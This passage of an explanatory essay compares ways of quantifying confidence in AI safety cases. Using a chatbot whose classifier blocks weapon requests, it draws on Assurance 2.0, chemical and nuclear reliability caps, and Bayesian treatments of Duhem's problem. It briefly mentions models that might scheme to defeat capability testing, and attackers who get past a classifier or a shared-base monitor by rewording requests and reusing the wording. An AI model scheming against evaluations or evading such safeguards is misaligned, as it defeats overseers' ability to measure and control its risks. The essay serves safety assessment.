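| Each step depends on the ones before it, and all are needed | Multiply the first by the confidence in each later step, given that the earlier ones succeed (here 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
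| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts and subtract the result from 1 | 0.55 |

The chatbot's two routes were combined using the rule for independent subclaims, which multiplies the doubts about them. The weighted average is for arguments that partition a problem into separate parts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts gives a weighted average of 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the partition is complete and has no overlaps gives 89.6%.

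Since the results run from 0.55 to 0.997, a mistake about how the subclaims are related can matter far more than an error of a few points in any of the inputs. An assessor who doesn't know the relationship can use the Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest probabilities that any form of dependence allows. For two claims X and Y, they are:

max(P(X), P(Y)) ≤ P(X or Y) ≤ min(1, P(X) + P(Y))

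max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

If an assessor is 49% confident in each of two subclaims, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence that at least one is true. The bounds allow a wide range, from 49% if the two are always true together to 98% if they never are.

After the tests, the chatbot's route A has a confidence of 0.8 and route B has 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The bounds put confidence in C between 0.855 and 1, compared with 0.971 under independence. It would be 0.855 if route B failed only when the model had the capability, which is when the public needs the classifier. It would be 1 if route B never failed in that situation. (These figures still assume that S and K are independent of each other. Without that assumption, confidence in route B could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.9, and the lowest possible confidence in C would be 0.85.)

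Before the tests, the range was 0.8 to 1. The tests therefore raised the guaranteed minimum by 0.055, slightly less than the credit of 0.063 under independence. A company that requires 0.95 before release can't meet that threshold with the bounds alone. It would need reason to believe that, if the model has the capability, route B has at most a one-in-four chance of failing.

### How a second argument can lower confidence

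Bloomfield and Rushby continue the software example with 95% confidence in testing and 90% in static analysis. The doubts are 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, so combined confidence is 99.5%. This figure depends on the side-claim that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. If confidence in the side-claim is 90%, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get an overall confidence of about 89.5%.

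They take this to show that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so the developer could gain more than five percentage points by deleting the static analysis from the argument, even though the analysis found nothing wrong. With these figures, including the static analysis lowers confidence unless the assessor is at least 95.5% sure of the side-claim.

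The trouble is that multiplying by 90% gives the conclusion no support at all in the remaining 10% of cases. That is too harsh if the only thing wrong is that the two methods aren't independent. Even if the methods share all their blind spots, testing still supports the conclusion with 95% confidence, and the Fréchet bounds confirm that the combination can't be worth less. An assessor who falls back on the better subclaim gets

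0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

or about 99%. This is still cautious, because it assumes that if the methods aren't fully independent, the second adds nothing.

Multiplying is correct for some other side-claims. If the engineers tested and analysed the same wrong version of the software, they learn little from either result about the version they will use. The same is true of the chatbot's K. Assessors should therefore separate two conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby's example combines, multiplying by their confidence that the evidence is relevant and using the fallback for doubts about independence.

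The choice affects the total confidence in C more than it affects the credit for the chatbot's tests. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the two routes are independent. After the tests, multiplying gives 0.874 confidence in C, while falling back on the better route gives 0.959, which is enough for release under the 0.95 rule. The credit for the tests is about 0.057 with multiplication and 0.062 with the fallback.

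### A trial on a frontier AI argument

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on an expanded part of the inability argument about cyberattacks. Their work predates the newer rules, so they used the product of confidences and the sum of doubts.

They first needed a way to assign probabilities to judgements about the future, such as whether managers would shut down a profitable system. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise them. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, in place of human experts, with roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed little between rounds.

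To check the method, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the published cyber argument. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, including the worries that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that models might scheme to defeat the fine-tuning used to test them.

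These estimates varied little when Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, so the method is fairly reproducible. It could still be inaccurate, because 50 copies of one model can share the same mistakes. If the estimates are roughly right, the most likely defeater had a 73% chance of being justified, so by the Fréchet bounds the argument had at most about a 27% chance of surviving all eight. Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of these defeaters, since the argument was an unfinished template.

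They illustrated the next stage with a claim that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The claim has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The company updates its safety case within five days of detection.
- It takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

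Barrett and colleagues gave these subclaims confidence of 48%, 81% and 56%. They chose the figures for illustration, not from the panel's answers. The 48%, for example, is the product of 60% confidence in the claim given the evidence and 80% confidence in its side-claim. Multiplying the three gives about 22%. Including a further side-claim, that no delays occur between the steps, at 80% confidence lowers the total to 17%. The sum of doubts gives zero confidence, because the doubts in the three subclaims already total more than 100%.

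When Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example with their newer rules, they also got 22% for the three steps. The steps form a conditional chain because the company can't update the safety case in response to an attack it hasn't detected. Bloomfield and Rushby read each estimate as already assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. On that reading, the product is the exact probability that every step meets its own deadline, even if the steps aren't independent. But the company could miss one of those deadlines and still meet the seven-day limit, for example if detection took two days and the update took three. The 22% may therefore be too low as a measure of confidence that the company will meet the seven-day limit.

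Even hypothetical numbers can help developers decide what to investigate. In the example, answering the doubt about detection would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues would look into detection first, both for this reason and because they expected it to take less effort. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such numbers are more useful for comparisons than as absolute measures of confidence.

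### A weak premise among strong ones

The case for putting soundness first draws heavily on a critique of numerical confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques and found counterexamples to nine. Where they could, they built these counterexamples by slightly changing the developers' own published examples, to avoid accusations of choosing unfair inputs.

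Graydon and Holloway's most important counterexample is an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with all 21 of its hazards. One technique gives this argument a confidence of 0.801. They then suppose that the evidence about one hazard turns out very badly, and support for the claim that the engineers eliminated it falls from 0.8 to 0.05. Overall confidence falls only to 0.765, and the technique still rates the argument as acceptable. Yet a single unhandled hazard can cause an accident however well the engineers have handled the other 20. Graydon and Holloway worry that engineers will see the acceptable overall confidence and not investigate the bad result.

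In another counterexample, describing 19 of the hazards as a single hazard lowers confidence from 0.765 to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence are the same. Confidence drops because the strong claims no longer outnumber the weak one. A third counterexample uses a different technique and varies confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Confidence in safety is 90.0% when the assessor is 99.9% sure the list is complete, and 86.4% when the assessor is only 0.1% sure.

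Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody using Assurance 2.0 would do the calculation on an argument with such a weak premise. An assessor would reject the subclaim in the logical check, which would leave everything above it unsupported. Their rules also handle the incomplete hazard list better, by multiplying by confidence in the list. If the assessor is almost certain that the list is incomplete, this reduces confidence in safety to less than 0.1%.

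This is a good answer to the extreme cases, but it relies entirely on the logical check. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most of their own rules aren't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. If 20 subclaims have confidence of 0.8 and one has 0.05, their equally weighted average is 0.76, much like the technique that Graydon and Holloway criticized. Any assessor would notice the 0.05. But if the weak subclaim had 0.6 and the others 0.95, the average would be 0.93, and some assessors might accept the weak subclaim. Assurance 2.0 has no fixed threshold for accepting a claim. An assessor has to look at the confidence in each subclaim as well as the total.

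Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about redescribed hazards is less convincing. They discuss two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived and say that confidence in each smaller part would be lower. A simpler defence is to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

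Graydon and Holloway most wanted a controlled experiment or historical study showing that assessors who use a technique reach trustworthy conclusions, and neither defence provides one. Practitioners seem to share their doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

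### Safeguards that help before anyone can prove it

Requiring soundness first creates a difficulty for safeguards that are useful but not yet well supported. Suppose that before the new tests, testers had sometimes got past the chatbot's classifier by rewording their requests, leaving an unresolved defeater. Route B would then be unsupported. If the safety case treated both routes as necessary subclaims, C would be unsupported too, even though the argument that the model lacks the capability had not changed.

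The company could repair the case by leaving the classifier out and relying on route A, which gives confidence of 0.8. The classifier would then get no credit, although it got 0.108 in the calculation based on changes in confidence. Once the new tests answered the defeater, the company could add route B and raise confidence in C to 0.971. The whole gain of 0.171 would then appear to come from the tests. In the other calculation, the tests get only 0.063, because the classifier had already contributed 0.108 before anyone ran them.

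This jump is awkward for a company deciding how to spend its money. A test that moves a classifier from just below the assessor's standard to just above it gets a lot of credit, while one that turns a poor classifier into a mediocre one gets none, even though the second might come with the larger reduction in risk. The company could also be left with no safety case. If assessors required 0.9 confidence in each route, both of the chatbot's routes would fail after the tests, although together they give 0.971 confidence if they are independent.

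There is still a good reason to be strict, because the 0.6 for the classifier before the tests is only as reliable as the assessor's understanding of the failures. The successful attacks may have used a rare trick, or anyone might be able to repeat them. They might also count against route A. An assessor who enters 0.6 without investigating further could miss this, which is the mistake Graydon and Holloway feared. If the harm could be very large, it is sensible to delay the safety case until someone has investigated.

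Bloomfield and Rushby's framework has two ways to recognize an imperfect safeguard. The simpler is to make a weaker claim. Red-team results that can't support the claim that the classifier blocks all serious attempts might still be strong evidence that it blocks at least half of them. Bloomfield and Rushby allow claims about probabilities in an argument, so the company could make a sound case for the weaker claim and then use it to argue about the level of risk.

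The other is a calculation of how bad things would be if the safety case were wrong:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is confidence in the safety case, R(ok) is the risk if the case is right, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the company relies only on the inability argument and is 0.8 confident in it. If the argument is right, the risk is negligible. If it is wrong, the risk of a chatbot-assisted attack without a classifier is one in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then one in 5,000 a year. A classifier that prevents half of the attacks reduces this to one in 10,000 but doesn't increase confidence in the inability argument. The company should therefore keep the classifier running even if its safety case doesn't rely on it.

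## Giving fixed, capped credit to layers that pass an independence rule

Engineers in the chemical and nuclear industries often decide how much credit to give a safeguard by checking it against a short list of conditions, rather than estimating their confidence in each premise. If the safeguard meets the conditions, they credit it with a set reduction in risk, up to a ceiling that even perfect test results can't raise. If it doesn't, they give it no credit, however much it may help in practice.

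### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers call their version layer of protection analysis. An engineer estimates how often an initiating event happens, which is an event that would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it. The engineer then multiplies that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, traces the method to a 2001 book and has since published guidelines on choosing these figures.

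A safeguard counts only if it is an independent protection layer. Engineers Ireland, another professional body, lists four tests for such a layer. It must be specific (it prevents the particular accident), independent (the performance of other safeguards doesn't affect it), dependable (it reduces risk by as much as the engineer claims) and auditable (someone regularly inspects and maintains it). An alarm, for example, counts only if the company maintains it and it gives the operator enough time to act. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that engineers often make mistakes when deciding which safeguards qualify, and that a safeguard can qualify for one hazard but not another.

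Suppose the controller on a chemical reactor fails once in ten years and lets the pressure rise. An alarm alerts the operator, but fails to prevent the accident one time in ten. An automatic trip then shuts the reactor down, and fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of accidents is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one in 10,000 years. The engineer then discovers that the alarm and the trip read the same pressure sensor, so a stuck sensor would disable both. The alarm loses its credit, and the frequency becomes

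0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

or one in 1,000 years. The alarm still works as well as it did before, but the safety case can no longer rely on it.

The accuracy of the new estimate depends on what share of the trip's failures the sensor causes. If the sensor causes half of them, the true frequency is about 0.00055 a year, so the first estimate was less than a fifth of the true value and the new one is nearly twice it. If the sensor causes only 1% of them, the true frequency is about 0.00011 a year, and the new estimate is about nine times too high. But the new estimate can't be too low if the trip's own failure rate is right, because the two layers can't both fail more often than the trip fails, which is one of the Fréchet bounds applied to failures. The trip's failure rate would be wrong if the controller also read that sensor, because a stuck sensor could then cause the pressure rise and disable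 the trip at the same time.

### How much credit a layer can earn

*Functional safety* (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission standard better known as IEC 61511, applies to chemical plants. It allows an ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day, to count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A company that wants to claim more has to design and manage the control system to the full safety standard. One reason for caution is that a control system can cause an accident as well as prevent one. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, says a separate limit covers that possibility, and engineers can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The controller in the example is already close to that limit.

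The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, is especially concerned about common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards together. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020), companies should not generally claim that such failures happen less often than once in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. Complex or novel systems may need a limit of one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR would consider a lower failure rate in exceptional circumstances if a company had a strong case.

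ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, gives the limits for software. A spare pump protects against random wear in the first pump, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes and may receive the same inputs. Software is also usually too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment.

| What the company claims | Best failure rate it can normally claim | Source |
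|---|---|---|
| An ordinary control system as a protective layer in a chemical plant | 1 in 10 demands | IEC |
| A nuclear computer system without a special justification | About 3 in 10 demands | ONR |
| Several low-integrity nuclear computer systems together | About 1 in 10 demands | ONR |
| One nuclear computer-based safety system with a full justification | 1 in 10,000 demands | ONR |
| Common-cause failure in a simple nuclear system | 1 in 100,000 demands | ONR |

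The combined limit in the third row prevents a company from adding up many small credits into a large one. Inspectors find it hard to tell whether several minor systems share a software fault, so they are suspicious of these systems even if each claim looks modest.

ONR may drop the numerical limits from its principles. In July 2026, it began consulting on a replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), whose sections on common-cause failure and programmable systems keep the reasoning but give no numerical limits. ONR aimed to publish the final version in December 2026, when its software guide was also due for review.

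### The Sizewell B protection system

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems to protect the reactor. The primary system runs on software, while the safety case treated the secondary system as simple hardware. Together they could fail no more than once in ten million demands. According to ONR, this typically meant multiplying one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary. The multiplication was easier to defend because simple hardware would not repeat a software mistake in the primary system.

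The company still had to justify its claim about the software. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that it used a two-legged argument under the "special case" procedure in the nuclear safety principles of the time. One leg relied on indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system, including testing and code analysis. Experts had to judge how strong each leg was. ONR still has a "special case" procedure for systems without reliability data. Companies have to examine the technical issues thoroughly, review precedents, get an independent assessment where warranted, and revisit the case as knowledge improves.

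These two legs are reasons to trust the primary system, whereas the secondary system is a second barrier. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra recommend keeping claims about a system's behaviour separate from claims about the quality of its safety case.

ONR now expects two legs for any nuclear computer system that is claimed to fail less than about three times in ten. The company must show that it produced the system well, and independent experts must examine the result. A stronger leg can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound, much as in Assurance 2.0. Bad results in one leg can also weaken the other. If the independent experts find many faults, the company must correct them, check whether its production process caused similar faults elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system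 is safe.

The number of tests a company needs depends on how much confidence it wants in its claimed failure rate. About 46,000 realistic tests without a failure support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence, while about 7,000 support it with 50% confidence.

### Limiting the cost of a mistake

Caps on credit are most useful when someone has wrongly assumed that two layers are independent. If a layer provides no reduction in risk, crediting it with a tenfold reduction makes the estimated risk ten times too low, whereas crediting it with a thousandfold reduction makes the estimate a thousand times too low.

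Even a small doubt about independence can therefore outweigh excellent test results. Suppose two layers each fail one time in 1,000. An assessor is 99% sure that they fail independently, but thinks that otherwise they always fail together. The probability that both fail is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

which is about 11 times the one in a million that multiplication alone would give. If each layer had been credited with failing one time in ten, the same doubt would raise the joint probability only from 0.01 to 0.0109. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, tackle this problem directly by including the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation. A ceiling is a cruder solution, but nobody has to estimate the doubt.

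A ceiling can also allow for doubt about auxiliary assumptions. Suppose that the chatbot is capable of helping with a weapon, and that without a classifier the risk of an attack would be one in 1,000 a year. Testers find that the classifier misses only one attack in 1,000, which seems to reduce the risk to one in a million. But the assessor gives K, the premise that the classifier's auxiliary assumptions hold, a probability of only 0.9. Assuming that the classifier stops nothing if K is false, the overall risk is

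0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000 a year. A tenfold ceiling on the classifier's credit would have given almost exactly the same answer.

### What ceilings get wrong

The ceiling worked well for the chatbot only because the doubt about K was 10%. If the doubt were 1%, the classifier would deserve credit for about a ninetyfold reduction, and if it were 50%, for only a twofold one. Any fixed number will be too strict for some safeguards and too generous for others. Engineers complain about this too, and Kenexis says the sentence that sets the limit on control-system failures is probably the most argued-over in IEC 61511.

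Pessimistic figures for software can also distort decisions about the rest of a plant. If engineers use realistic failure rates for the pumps but capped reliability for the software, importance measures may lead them to spend money on the software even though the pumps are more dangerous. A research report for ONR found that engineers lacked guidance on realistic software figures that would keep software failures from artificially dominating the results. ONR's guide partly solves this by letting companies use best estimates in the whole-plant risk model while keeping the cap on claims about the software itself.

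Another complaint is that ceilings don't reward better evidence. About 460,000 tests without a failure would statistically support a failure rate of one in 100,000, but a nuclear company would get no more credit for them than for 46,000. The limit has some justification, because running more of the same tests doesn't show that they resemble real use. Companies can also earn more credit in steps before they reach the final ceiling. For a nuclear system of middling importance, ONR initially accepts a claim of one failure in 100 demands, and one in 1,000 if the evidence is stronger.

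The credit's insensitivity to bad evidence is more worrying. If the chatbot's classifier went from missing one attack in 1,000 to missing one in 50, it would still qualify for its full tenfold credit. The total risk stated in the safety case wouldn't change, although 20 times as many attacks would get past the classifier. The company would notice only if it kept retesting the classifier and checked the results.

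The most serious problem for AI is that these failure rates assume no adversary. ONR expects statistical tests to include each kind of demand in proportion to how often it occurs in operation, but an attacker chooses the demands and changes them to find a weakness. If a classifier missed one request in 100 at random, someone who tried 100 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. They could then reuse the wording that worked and share it with others, and the classifier might miss it every time. Even a tenfold credit would then be far too generous. The process and nuclear industries do consider sabotage, but largely through security assessments, which don't turn an average failure rate into a limit on what a determined attacker can do.

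### A classifier and a monitor built on one model

Suppose the company adds a monitor to the chatbot and builds it from the same base model as the classifier. In separate tests, the monitor and the classifier each miss one attack in ten. The company multiplies these figures and claims that only one attack in 100 will get past both.

ONR's definition of diverse software covers the design, the programming language, the supporting software and all the staff involved. A company that claims very high reliability from diversity must show that the systems, and the ways it made them, differ in every respect, and it should claim less if they have anything in common. The classifier and the monitor share the training and much of the internal structure of their base model, so a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. Under a rule like ONR's, the company should count them as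 one layer that misses one attack in ten, unless it can show that they fail independently.

The two would be even less independent if the monitor saw only the traffic that reached the classifier. The monitor could also fail the other tests. If it flags conversations for staff to read the next day, the user will already have the instructions by the time anyone acts.

Using a different base model, with different training data and a different team, would strengthen the case for a second credit. But ONR says that, despite significant research, how to show that two complex computer systems fail independently is still an open question. For the most demanding nuclear functions, it normally expects the second system to be simple hardware. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be a safeguard that doesn't interpret language, such as an identity check before anyone can open an account. The company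 would still have to show that the check stops the people it is worried about.

The company could instead test the classifier and the monitor together and treat them as one layer. If only one attack in 50 got past the pair, the monitor would be stopping four-fifths of the attacks the classifier missed. But with a tenfold ceiling, the pair would get no more credit than the classifier alone, so a company that cared only about its safety case would have no reason to pay for the monitor.

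## Dividing credit and blame between a safeguard and its auxiliary assumptions

A joint test of the classifier and the monitor shows how many attacks get past the pair, but not which of the two stopped the rest. The result may also depend on details of the test, such as how the engineers routed the requests. On the fourth view, a test bears on a safeguard and its auxiliary assumptions together, so an assessor has to work out how much of a good or bad result is due to each. Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for more than a century, mostly in cases of bad results.

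### What a failed test leaves open

The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that a physicist "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test" (quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). Every prediction relies on a group of hypotheses, including some about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of them is false, but not which. Duhem adds that a physicist who blames one hypothesis implicitly trusts all the others, and that the verdict is justified only to the extent that this trust is (quoted in Mayo, 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

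The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to knowledge in general. He thought people could keep any belief despite contrary evidence if they changed enough of their other beliefs. Gershman (2019) describes the resulting Duhem-Quine thesis as the claim that this "credit assignment problem" has no solution. Shifting the blame to another assumption is sometimes justified, but it can also protect a false theory for a long time. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune.

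Suppose testers send the chatbot a disguised request for weapon instructions, and it answers. There are several possible explanations:

- The classifier read the request and judged it harmless.
- The request never reached the classifier, perhaps because the company forgot to connect it to the mobile app.
- The threat model, which describes who might attack and what help they would need, was wrong, and the testers counted a harmless textbook question as dangerous.
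- The test was faulty. The testers may have used an old version of the classifier, or their scoring program may have mistaken a refusal for an answer.

Only the first explanation counts against S, the premise that the classifier works. The others count against K, the premise that its auxiliary assumptions hold. The company needs to know which explanation is right because each calls for a different repair: it could retrain the classifier, reroute the traffic, rewrite the threat model or rerun the test.

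### How a trusted assumption can take the blame

Bayesians reply to Duhem that a failed prediction can lower confidence in some hypotheses in the group much more than in others. Jon Dorling gave the standard example in 1979. Astronomers had observed that the moon was gradually speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated from Newton's theory that it should do so at about the observed rate. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected figure didn't match. Astronomers continued to trust Newton's theory and instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

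Dorling (1982) revisits the calculation in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. An astronomer starts with 0.9 confidence in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption, and treats them as independent. The table multiplies the starting probability of each combination by the probability that combination gives to the observed motion, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

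| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Starting probability | Probability of the observation | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.100 |

Confidence in Newton's theory barely changes, at 0.897, while confidence in the auxiliary assumption collapses to 0.003.

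The probabilities in the fourth column are Dorling's estimates. One is zero because the theory and the assumption together ruled out the observation. If some neglected influence was at work, the motion could have taken many values, and Dorling estimated a 1/20 chance that it would have the right sign and be within 10% of the right size. The 1/1,000 is for the case where Newton was wrong but nothing disturbed the earth's rotation. Dorling guessed that about 1/50 of the belief astronomers gave to rival theories went to theories that would produce such an effect, and multiplied this by 1/20. Since the 1/20 is a factor in every non-zero row, it cancels out. The 1/50 shifts nearly all the blame onto the auxiliary assumption, because almost every rival to Newton's theory had the same trouble explaining the moon's motion.

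Dorling also reversed the starting probabilities, with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the assumption fell to 0.067. He concluded that it is a mistake to expect the most probable hypothesis to fall least. An assessor also has to ask how well the alternatives to each hypothesis would explain the result.

Those reversed figures happen to match the chatbot's figures for S and K before the new tests. But the cases differ, because Newton's rivals couldn't easily explain the moon's motion, whereas a bad classifier explains an answered request very well. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the debate, reports that Dorling thought it reasonable to discount a refutation only if the theory was much more probable than not and no plausible rival could readily explain the result. A classifier with 0.6 confidence meets neither condition.

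The same chapter describes a less successful use of the method. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element was a multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of the 36 his hypothesis implied, and Prout's supporters blamed the measurements. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach started with 0.9 confidence in Prout's hypothesis and 0.6 in the measurements, and calculated that the discrepancy should lower these to 0.878 and 0.073. They took this to show that Prout's supporters had been rational. But Prout was wrong, and chemists on the Continent had doubted him from the start. The calculation can show that people drew sensible conclusions from their starting beliefs, but those beliefs may still be bad. A company that starts with great confidence in its classifier and little in its testers should therefore be wary of a result that favors the classifier.

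### If a failure shows only that something is wrong

Strevens objected in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian answer begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. In the moon example, someone who doubts that evidence can ever apportion blame would ask what justifies the 1/50.

Strevens's alternative uses less information. He considers the effect of learning only that the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption aren't both true. To apply this to route B, suppose the testers count any answer to a dangerous request as a failure, whether or not the answer is accurate. A failure then refutes the combination of S and K but says nothing about A, the premise that the model lacks the capability. If S and K were independent before the test, the formula is:

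new P(S) = P(S) × (1 − P(K)) / (1 − P(S)P(K))

Here that is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or about 0.13. Swapping S and K gives 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.78, for the auxiliary assumptions. The classifier gets most of the blame because the assessor initially trusted it less.

The formula also quantifies Duhem's warning by showing how much the verdict on S depends on confidence in K. If confidence in K had been 0.5, confidence in S would have fallen only to 0.43, whereas with 0.99 it would have fallen to about 0.015.

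Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's idealization is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. The formula gives the full effect of a failure on S and K only if the failure is equally probable in the three remaining cases: a bad classifier with sound assumptions, a good classifier with false assumptions, and both wrong. Real evidence usually favors some of these cases over others. Strevens replied that they had misunderstood his aim, which was to isolate the part of the effect that comes from refuting the combination.

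This is a reasonable defence, but an assessor needs the whole effect. It is the number from Strevens's formula multiplied by a correction:

P(S | result) = P(S | S and K not both true) × P(result | S true, K false) / P(result | S and K not both true)

Suppose the only auxiliary assumption in doubt is that all traffic passes through the classifier, and the log for the failed request contains no classifier score. If the request bypassed the classifier, the score would certainly be missing. If the request reached it, a logging fault would leave the score missing one time in 20. With the same starting figures as before, the correction is about 3.9, which brings confidence in S back up to 0.51. Confidence in K falls to 0.15, so the missing score has moved most of the blame to K.

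Dorling and Strevens therefore disagree less about the arithmetic than it appears from their numbers. When Dorling considers a crucial experiment, in which a rival theory predicts the result as well as possible, his equations also give 0.13 and 0.78 for the chatbot. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two models and favors Dorling's. Strevens's formula is a good starting point when a safety team knows only that the test failed, but the team should use Dorling's fuller calculation once it has logs.

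The failed test has refuted route B as it stood, whichever premise is to blame, so confidence in C drops to the 0.8 that route A provides. The division of blame matters for which repair the company makes next. Without the log, making sure that all traffic reaches the classifier would raise confidence in C only to 0.83, while replacing the classifier with one that certainly works would raise it to 0.96. With the log, making sure that all traffic reaches the classifier would raise it to 0.90, and replacing the classifier would raise it to 0.83.

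Inspecting the routing directly would be better still. After a failure, S and K are no longer independent, because if either is false, that would explain the failure and leave less reason to doubt the other. If engineers without the log find a gap in the routing, the gap fully explains the failure, and confidence in S returns to 0.6. If they establish that there was no gap, and no other auxiliary assumption is in doubt, the classifier must be at fault.

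### Earning the verdict

Mayo thinks these calculations reconstruct a verdict without justifying it. She calls Dorling's example a homework problem, because one can choose starting beliefs that make the theorem assign blame as desired. In the chatbot example, an outside assessor starts with 0.6 for the classifier and 0.9 for the auxiliary assumptions, and blames the classifier. If the company starts with 0.9 and 0.6, Strevens's formula gives 0.78 for the classifier and 0.13 for the assumptions, so the company blames the test. Both reason correctly from the same failure, but neither gives the other a reason to change their mind.

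Mayo holds that people can justifiably blame or clear a hypothesis only by testing it severely, with a test that would probably have exposed an error had there been one. She distinguishes having evidence that an auxiliary assumption is false from lacking good evidence that it is true. She argues that the mismatch with the moon's motion left astronomers without good evidence that the assumption was true, whereas Dorling's 0.003 describes having evidence that it was false. They couldn't fairly blame Newton's theory until they had ruled out tidal friction, or blame tidal friction until they had tested for it.

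For the chatbot, this means testing the auxiliary assumptions one at a time. Engineers could send marked, harmless requests through the website, the mobile app and every other way in, and check that the classifier scored each one. Karl Popper held that theories earn their standing by surviving attempts to refute them. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends his philosophy of science and argues that auxiliary hypotheses can also earn standing this way.

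A Bayesian can accept all of this advice. Suppose the audit catches a gap 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then raises confidence in K from 0.9 to about 0.995. If the chatbot later fails a test, confidence in S falls from 0.6 to less than 0.01, whereas without the audit it would fall to 0.13. The severe test of K has made later evidence about S much more informative. Mayo would still object, with reason, that nobody measured the 0.9 or the 0.6. But her method doesn't tell the company how confident to be if it must decide on release before it finishes testing, and she grants that scientists can't always probe the errors they need to.

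The two sides also disagree about the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers at Sobral, in Brazil, photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to measure how far the sun bent their light. One telescope's results agreed with Einstein's theory, and a slightly larger telescope's results agreed with Newton's. Dorling says the astronomers rejected the second set because heat could have distorted the larger telescope's mirror and made an Einsteinian result look Newtonian, while nobody could think of a fault that would do the reverse. He adds that there was no direct evidence of distortion at the time. Mayo says Arthur Eddington and others won the argument with a detailed analysis of the data that implicated the mirror, and nobody cared how strongly Eddington believed in Einstein's theory.

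On either account, the astronomers asked which faults could have produced which results. A company can do the same if its own testers fail to beat the classifier and outside testers succeed. Unskilled or hurried testers could easily make a weak classifier look strong. The outsiders' success would be misleading only if something were wrong with their access or scoring, which the company can check from the logs. Unless it finds such a fault, it should usually give more weight to the outsiders' result.

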